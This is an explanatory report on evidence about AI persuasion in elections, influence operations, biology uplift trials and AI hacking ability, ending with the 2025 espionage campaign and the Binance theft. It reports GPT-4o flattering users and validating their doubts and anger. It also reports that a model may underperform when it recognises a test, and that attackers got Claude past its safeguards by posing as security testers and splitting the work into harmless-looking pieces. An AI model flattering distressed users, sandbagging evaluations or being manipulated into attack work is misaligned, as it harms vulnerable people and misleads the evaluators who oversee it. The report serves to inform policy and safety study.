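A partner at Vector Political, another such company, says in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The partner also says the company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each person received several texts.

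By a rough calculation, such a campaign might change few votes. In the American voter experiment, about one participant in 25 reported changing how they intended to vote. At that rate, if 15% of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin (1,500 people) had a long conversation, the chatbot would have changed 60 votes. If all 10,000 had a full conversation, it would have changed only 400. People who answer a campaign's texts may, however, be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants.

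The cost of reaching people also limits how much campaigns save by using AI. Simon cites an estimate that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but far smaller than the difference between paying a canvasser and running a chatbot.

Voters can also start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the midterms might be the first American elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. In one case it described, a voter asked Claude how to help stop a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, and Claude advised choosing the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another rival. People who consult a chatbot in this way are already paying attention to it. Such requests were rare, though. In Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude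 in late September, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01%, or 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Interest may have been higher in the final days before the election.

Tadepalli looks for an effect in the election results. Republicans did most of the spending on AI-made advertisements, so they should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a huge effect but doesn't rule out a small one, because the outcome would have been the same if the advertisements had gained Republicans half a point while other errors in the polls overstated their support by four and a half. In Wisconsin and West Virginia, chatbots were texting voters on behalf of a liberal judge and a Democrat, so someone could equally credit the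 chatbots with the Democrats' success, but the election results support neither conclusion.

A campaign could get better evidence by texting a random half of its list and surveying both halves afterwards, but the list would have to be enormous. If 1% of people reply and their support rises by 4 points, the average effect across everyone texted is 0.04 points. For a question with two answers and an even split, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a margin of error of 0.04 points requires about 12 million people in each half (1.96 × 50 × √(2/*n*) = 0.04). The total, 24 million, is more than the number of people who vote in any American state.

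### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments and others who run networks of fake accounts have fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since May 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups that used ChatGPT for such operations, including some in Russia, China and Iran. In the first report, it graded five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation scores 2 if its material appears on several platforms or spreads beyond the community where it began, but not both, and 6 if it leads to policy change or violence. None of the five scored above 2, as Tadepalli notes, and many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

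The operators in that report used models much weaker than those that now beat champion debaters, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. In November 2026 Tadepalli still described the operations in OpenAI's reports as "hilariously ineffective". But a developer can report only what it detects on its own service. OpenAI has no record of an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and an operation that passes for a group of ordinary citizens may go unnoticed.

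Researchers outside the companies can often count an operation's messages more easily than they can measure its effects. *Digital Yard Signs*, a study from Clemson University, describes a network of accounts that supported Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024. On several days, the network posted more than 1,000 replies supporting Trump or attacking the Democratic candidates. These counts do not show whether the network changed anyone's vote.

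### Alleged harm to people in distress

Getting people's attention is not an obstacle when they choose to talk to a chatbot for hours about their own lives. The most serious allegations against chatbots involve such conversations. In most of these cases, the chatbot allegedly went along with a user's delusions or despair, whereas the persuasion experiments tested chatbots that argued against people's views.

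In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, after finding that the model had become too flattering and was validating users' doubts and anger, which could contribute to such problems. OpenAI confirmed this behavior, but its account does not establish that the behavior harmed anyone. The company reversed the change much faster than any legislature could have acted, but it had failed to catch the problem before release.

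In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, alleging that its product contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

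OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill or in despair without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some. To learn how many it made worse, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

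Ordinary persuasion experiments would miss this kind of harm. If a chatbot moved one user in 10,000 by 80 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.008 points. No experiment in this field is large enough to detect that, but a chatbot with 800 million users would have moved 80,000 people by 80 points.

### The dispute over real-world impact

Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion under unusually easy conditions. Participants have agreed to listen, may not hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. In ordinary life, people close the door or keep scrolling. Simon agrees, and thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention.

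Linch places current AI between a typical person and a typical professional persuader, and trusts the weak signs of real-world impact more than the experiments. Linch disagrees with the experimenters partly about what counts as persuasion, and includes deception, building relationships, capturing the attention of a mass audience and inventing new ideologies. A model could beat a champion debater in a typed conversation and still be mediocre at most of these.

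One reply to the sceptics is that successful covert persuasion is hard to detect. The Zurich researchers reported that in four months of posting, nobody on the Reddit forum raised the suspicion that their accounts were using AI, although its members are used to scrutinising arguments. If the researchers had been propagandists, the public might never have found out. Reports on influence operations similarly miss the ones that go undetected. But a persuader who shifted millions of people by ten points would leave traces in polls, sales or election results, even if nobody identified the cause. The absence of such traces is good evidence against very large effects, but weak evidence against effects of a point or less.

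Another reply is that campaigns have only begun to use these tools. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with ten campaigns in its first year and by July 2026 was about halfway to its target of more than 100, according to WNYC. Republican strategists told Javaid that they were still learning to use AI in advertisements. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid adds that the data AI companies gathered during these elections will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. Such targeting may help less than the companies hope, since personal details added little to persuasion in the experiments.

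A search for persuasive chatbots would also miss some uses of AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns used AI to simulate groups of voters and predict how they would respond to an advertisement. If this works, AI can make a campaign more persuasive even if every word voters hear comes from a person.

The time governments have to revise the rules depends on why the effects seen in 2026 were small. If the main reason is that campaigns are inexperienced, governments have until campaigns learn to hold people's attention, which could take one or two elections. If most people will never discuss politics with a machine for long, the effects could stay small indefinitely. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. For the most popular chatbots, only the companies that run them have the records to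 do this.

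## Tests and trials of AI help with dangerous biology

Researchers can measure persuasion directly, because trying to change a volunteer's mind about a basic income does little harm. They can't safely do the same for biological weapons, so they rely on substitute tests. In the simplest, they put written questions to an AI model. In others, they ask it why an experiment failed, or compare novices who use AI to plan and analyse experiments at a computer with novices who don't. In the most demanding, novices work in a laboratory for weeks. None of these tests covers every step towards a weapon.

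### Written questions and troubleshooting

Developers used to cite a model's below-expert scores on biology tests as evidence that it could not help much with a weapon. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that models now beat experts on most such tests, so developers can no longer rely on this evidence. Some tests have also become too easy to distinguish one new model from the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this has happened with a set of long questions about biological threats.

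In 2025, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere published a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, of which 172 include images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and no others. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not consult AI or colleagues. They answered about 22% correctly.

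In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. By July 2026 the best models were scoring around 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The scoring makes the gap in knowledge look larger than it is. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right 22% of the time. Raising accuracy per statement by 14 points, to 88%, more than doubles that figure, to 53%.

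A good score shows that a model can solve a problem that an expert has already described in technical language. A novice has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter before asking for help. Real laboratory results are also messier than exam questions. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, so in November 2026 the company released a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data.

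The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone further by checking some of the models' advice in a laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. AISI found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. The models were up to 90% better at troubleshooting, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

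The institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The significance of that increase depends on the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 5% would leave nearly everyone unable to write feasible instructions, whereas a rise from 15% to 75% would mean that most people could. Someone with good instructions would still have to carry them out.

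### Novices at a computer

Testing novices with a model shows whether they can get useful answers from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

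On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, which was more than the experts scored. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, AI raised novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

With AI, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers' headline result, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. The sample was also small. Ten participants without a science background did the written tests, alternately with and without AI, and another 47 with scientific training did the longer programming tasks.

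On one long virology task, AI made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the main scientific paper on the subject, and think this removed the need to search for it. If so, part of AI's benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right source, and people who already have good sources would gain less.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices sometimes distrusted correct answers or failed to ask for the help they needed. People could become more capable as they get used to working with AI, even if the models stop improving. Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle, since the written comments of about 90% of the novices using AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

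Planning an attack is another computer-based task, though success is harder to define. In 2023 the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant difference between the plans of those with and without AI. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, run mostly at Amazon, that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recruited people with limited training, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

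In every field, some of the AI's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a substantial improvement over ordinary internet research only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. A model can give excellent instructions and still add little to what a determined person could find without it. The study tested the model before release, and Amazon used the results to help decide on safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can get from the model.

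### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI.

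Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five safe tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance. AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 79.7% succeeded with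 AI and 62.5% without. But they tested only for improvement, and when several tasks are compared, one may reach significance by chance.

Since Hong's trial used models from the same period as the computer-based study, the two can be set side by side.

| Task for novices | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

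The percentages measure different things, so the gains are not strictly comparable. The pattern still fits the view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions. Hong's trial showed no sign of this in the cell task, but it had too few experienced participants to test this well.

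The result for the core tasks is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group completed them. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that range corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%.

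The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But participants with AI also got further through the work, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded stages.

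Some of the omissions made the task easier than real weapons work. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all materials, so nobody had to get past the checks that some synthetic DNA suppliers make. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of carrying their own products through from start to finish. Other conditions made the task harder. Participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend years.

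### Missing skill or bad advice

The trial's result supports two different forecasts, depending on why participants failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better chatbots may help little, because delicate movements are hard to learn from written descriptions. If the models gave them bad advice, newer models could quickly remove that obstacle.

Participants' opinions suggest that hands-on skill mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show physical technique. Over time, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

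*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis that suggests the opposite. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose which of the supplied materials to combine and how, one decision in the DNA task that could be made entirely at a computer.

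Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as asking for materials, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, or 41% of those 29. The original records implied a rate of only 21%, because they counted 56 people as having chosen correctly. Many of them had asked for several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones, so the records made failures of planning look like failures in the lab work.

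If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Novices would still have to follow the improved advice and complete the other tasks.

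The trial also suggests that the simpler work requires less skill than experts thought. They had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Inexperience was still an obstacle in the trial, since most participants failed at the harder tasks, but it may not be one for somebody with a year of practice.

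The UK AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues could have made their result sound similarly alarming by reporting only that about two thirds of their novices with AI grew cells. More than half of the novices without AI also grew them.

### Why trials describe models that companies have already replaced

Companies often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, while a laboratory trial takes months. According to an article for METR by one of the trial's co-authors, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, too late for either to affect the result much.

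Preparation took much longer than the sessions. Four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. The analysis appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By November 2026, when the reanalysis came out, the models in the trial were more than a year old and Anthropic had released several newer generations.

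The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper written tests for each model in between. This would help, but the delay would still be considerable. If a trial has two months of sessions and six months of analysis, as Hong's did, the models it started with are at least eight months old when the results appear. With a new trial every six months, the latest published results would describe models between 8 and 14 months old. Faster analysis or a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear would shorten the delay.

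Funding a trial seems to be easier than finding people to run it. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so testing an extra model adds little. METR's author found it harder to assemble a team that could run a trial well than to fund one.

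A late trial result is most useful when a company can still act on it. The co-author accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk from a model that stays on a company's own computers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if the result is worrying. This does not work for open-weight models. If they trail closed models in biology by four to eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for general ability, an open model could match the closed model being tested before the results come out.

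If officials wait for a trial after a worrying written test, they delay their response by months. Companies need time too, since the filters that block dangerous biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. METR's author therefore thinks developers should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

### How developers judge their newest models

A company about to release a model cannot wait for an outside trial, so it relies on its own tests and on judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

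Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as needing stricter safeguards in 2025, partly because the company's own trials found that the model helped novices considerably with planning to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as reaching CB-1 in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Each time, the company acted without a laboratory trial showing that the model would let novices make weapons.

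Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 has become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and in November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either.

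*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published tests, quotes results from participants who worked with Mythos 5.2 on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for results obtained with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

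These results are consistent with Anthropic's decision. The model saved experts a lot of time, but judging which ideas are new and workable is a large part of what a rare expert contributes. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have changed the company's decision.

Outsiders have little to compare these judgements with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rates Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant to real risk among the tests it reviews, but notes that only Anthropic runs them and that they follow no common standard. Trials with experts are also harder to design than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and it is harder to tell whether a new idea would work than whether someone has followed a known procedure.

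Mowshowitz also doubts that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens. Somebody may find a way around the models' recurring failures, and a model that had seemed unhelpful could quickly become useful. New software that lets the model check its own ideas might be enough, without any new training, and a test before release would miss an improvement that came afterwards.

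Laboratory trials could also miss a sudden jump in ability, because the share of people who complete several tasks can rise steeply as they get better at each one. If the three core tasks in Hong's trial were independent and equally difficult, a completion rate of 6.6% would mean that about 40% of people succeeded at each task. Raising that to 60% would more than triple the completion rate, to 22%, and raising it to 80% would bring the completion rate to 51%. The real tasks overlapped and differed in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the result could change from one trial to the next.

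Models that recognise a test may also hold back. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this as one possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results, though the model may instead have been less helpful.

Anthropic has restricted access without waiting for CB-2. It limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations because of the model's abilities in biology and hacking, and offers the public the same model with stricter safeguards as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that releasing models this capable to everyone risks misuse. A government could likewise attach lighter duties to earlier signs of progress. In Hong's trial, the records of each stage hinted that AI was helping, although the completion rate did not. A rise in the figures for each stage could warn officials while few novices can finish the work.

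## Measured growth and recorded misuse of hacking ability

Researchers can measure hacking more easily than other dangerous know-how. They can safely let a model attack computers built for the purpose, and a test takes hours instead of months. Success is also easy to judge, because an attack either gets into the system or fails. On these tests, AI's hacking ability has been growing several-fold a year. AI's contribution to real attacks is much harder to measure, because investigators usually see the damage but not the attackers' exchanges with a model.

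### The time-horizon measure

Because models outgrow tests, METR measures their ability with a time horizon. It ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and a model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes on METR's set of 228 software tasks.

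Evaluators work out a horizon in four steps.

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, or experts estimate how long they would take.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. The evaluators fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a task that takes a person *t* minutes and a model with a horizon of *h* minutes, the curve typically has the form

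chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. An evaluator who required 80% reliability would report a horizon of only 15 minutes for the same model, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

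The measure refers to a person's working time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that it is not how long an AI agent can work unattended, and that a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. In METR's data, human time tracks how hard a task is for AI well overall, but the relationship bends between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a doubling in that range may not represent the same progress as a doubling elsewhere.

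### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. The institute requires 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

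In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Leaving out any one model changes the newer estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range reflects only the choice of models, not errors in the times humans take on the tasks, which AISI measured for just over a third of the tasks and took from experts' estimates for the rest.

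A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, involving ten security professionals, found a doubling time for AI hacking ability of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which gives the following figures.

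| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026, lowest | 4.1 | 7.6 times | 58 times | 440 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 times | 34 times | 200 times |
| AISI, February 2026, highest | 5.0 | 5.3 times | 28 times | 150 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times | 19 times | 80 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8.0 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |

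If a 16-minute horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about an hour and a half in one year, nine hours in two and 54 hours in three. If it doubled every 8 months, it would reach only six hours after three years. The faster rate would therefore produce a horizon nine times as long in the time a government might take to legislate. If 40-hour tasks were the dangerous length and a rule took 36 months, the government would have to start work when the horizon was 12 minutes, assuming the faster rate.

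Progress soon appeared to outpace even the faster estimate. An increase from 16 minutes to eight hours is almost five doublings, which should take 23 months at that rate. But within about eight months of Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take a person more than eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also far exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. It also could not determine how far their horizons extended, because its longest task takes a person 12 hours. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

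AISI also runs longer tests on simulated company networks, where the model starts with access to one part and must work its way through the rest. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, 6 successes are consistent with a true rate from about 30% to 80%. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, on which the version AISI tested earlier had failed.

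Hacking ability does not seem to be advancing faster than related abilities. AISI calculates that METR's horizon for ordinary software work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, about as fast as the horizon for hacking. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, progress in programming gives governments some warning about hacking, but developers can't avoid the danger simply by not training models to hack.

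*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled steadily, every seven months, between 2019 and 2025. The research note predicts that if computing power grows at half the rate, this length will also grow at half the rate. A doubling time of 4.7 months would then become 9.4 months, and growth over three years would be 14-fold instead of 200-fold. The prediction assumes that AI does not greatly speed up its own development.

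Governments also need companies' cooperation to keep measuring AI abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly excluded AISI from pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had helped test Anthropic's earlier models before release.

### Models that developers held back

Mythos Preview was strong enough that Anthropic did not offer it to the public. On 7 April 2026 the company instead gave access to a group of technology and security firms through its Project Glasswing programme. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI makes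 its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes the users as vetted people responsible for critical infrastructure.

Anthropic first split a safeguarded Fable from a restricted Mythos in June, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At first it let only a few trusted partners use Mythos 5. The next version, Mythos 5.1, had the strongest hacking abilities Anthropic had released up to then. By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

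The public versions are only as safe as their safeguards. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 in July that blocks more than 99% of attempts to bypass them with one particular technique. The US government had restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a few weeks because of that technique. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can close an account long before the hundredth attempt, but a patient attacker can keep trying from a new one.

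Holding back one company's model also does little if a rival releases something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* accepts that restrictions give time to repair particular flaws in particular products, but argues that they delay attackers from gaining general hacking ability for a much shorter time.

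Open-weight models still lagged behind closed ones in the summer. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results on 23 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. In a simulated network attack, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap between the versions available to the public was smaller than these figures suggest.

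### The espionage campaign of 2025

Until 2025, criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants, to write more convincing messages, translate, research targets and write malicious software faster. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Claude had done most of the work itself. The company had discovered the campaign in September through its own monitoring, and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state.

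*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operations. Anthropic said the group behind them targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets, set up the system that gave Claude its instructions and approved a handful of important decisions in each attack. They also deceived Claude by posing as security testers and dividing the work into pieces that looked harmless.

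If people did only 10–20% of the work, and their time was the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That is probably the most worrying implication of the campaign, because a large spy agency may be limited mainly by how many skilled staff it has. But Claude's output sometimes included login details that did not work, or public information labelled as secret, so somebody had to check it. The 10–20% figure also doesn't show how many of the break-ins the group could have achieved without AI.

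Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account, since outsiders did not have access to the conversations. The company had an interest in appearing vigilant, but it was also admitting that attackers had misused its product for weeks. It investigated for about ten days, during which it closed accounts and warned victims.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it. On 3 November Binance published the results of its own investigation, which found that a fake job interview had led to the hack (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

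The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, someone posing as a project director at an invented company approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

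On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's online wallets. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the money.

Experts disagree about how important AI was to the Binance theft. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks Binance's own AI tool was the only novelty, and says of the other steps that "None of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post). Experts who spoke to Bloomberg suspected that the hackers had also used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). The experts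 inferred this from the attack's complexity and precision, and nobody has confirmed it.

The speed of the theft is weak evidence that the hackers used AI. Researchers at Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that the hackers took the money in as little as 20 minutes and must have automated the transfers (Sabin, 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*), but an ordinary program can move money that fast. The same group had stolen $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, before any of the models that developers later held back. The hackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so investigators may never learn what else the hackers used.

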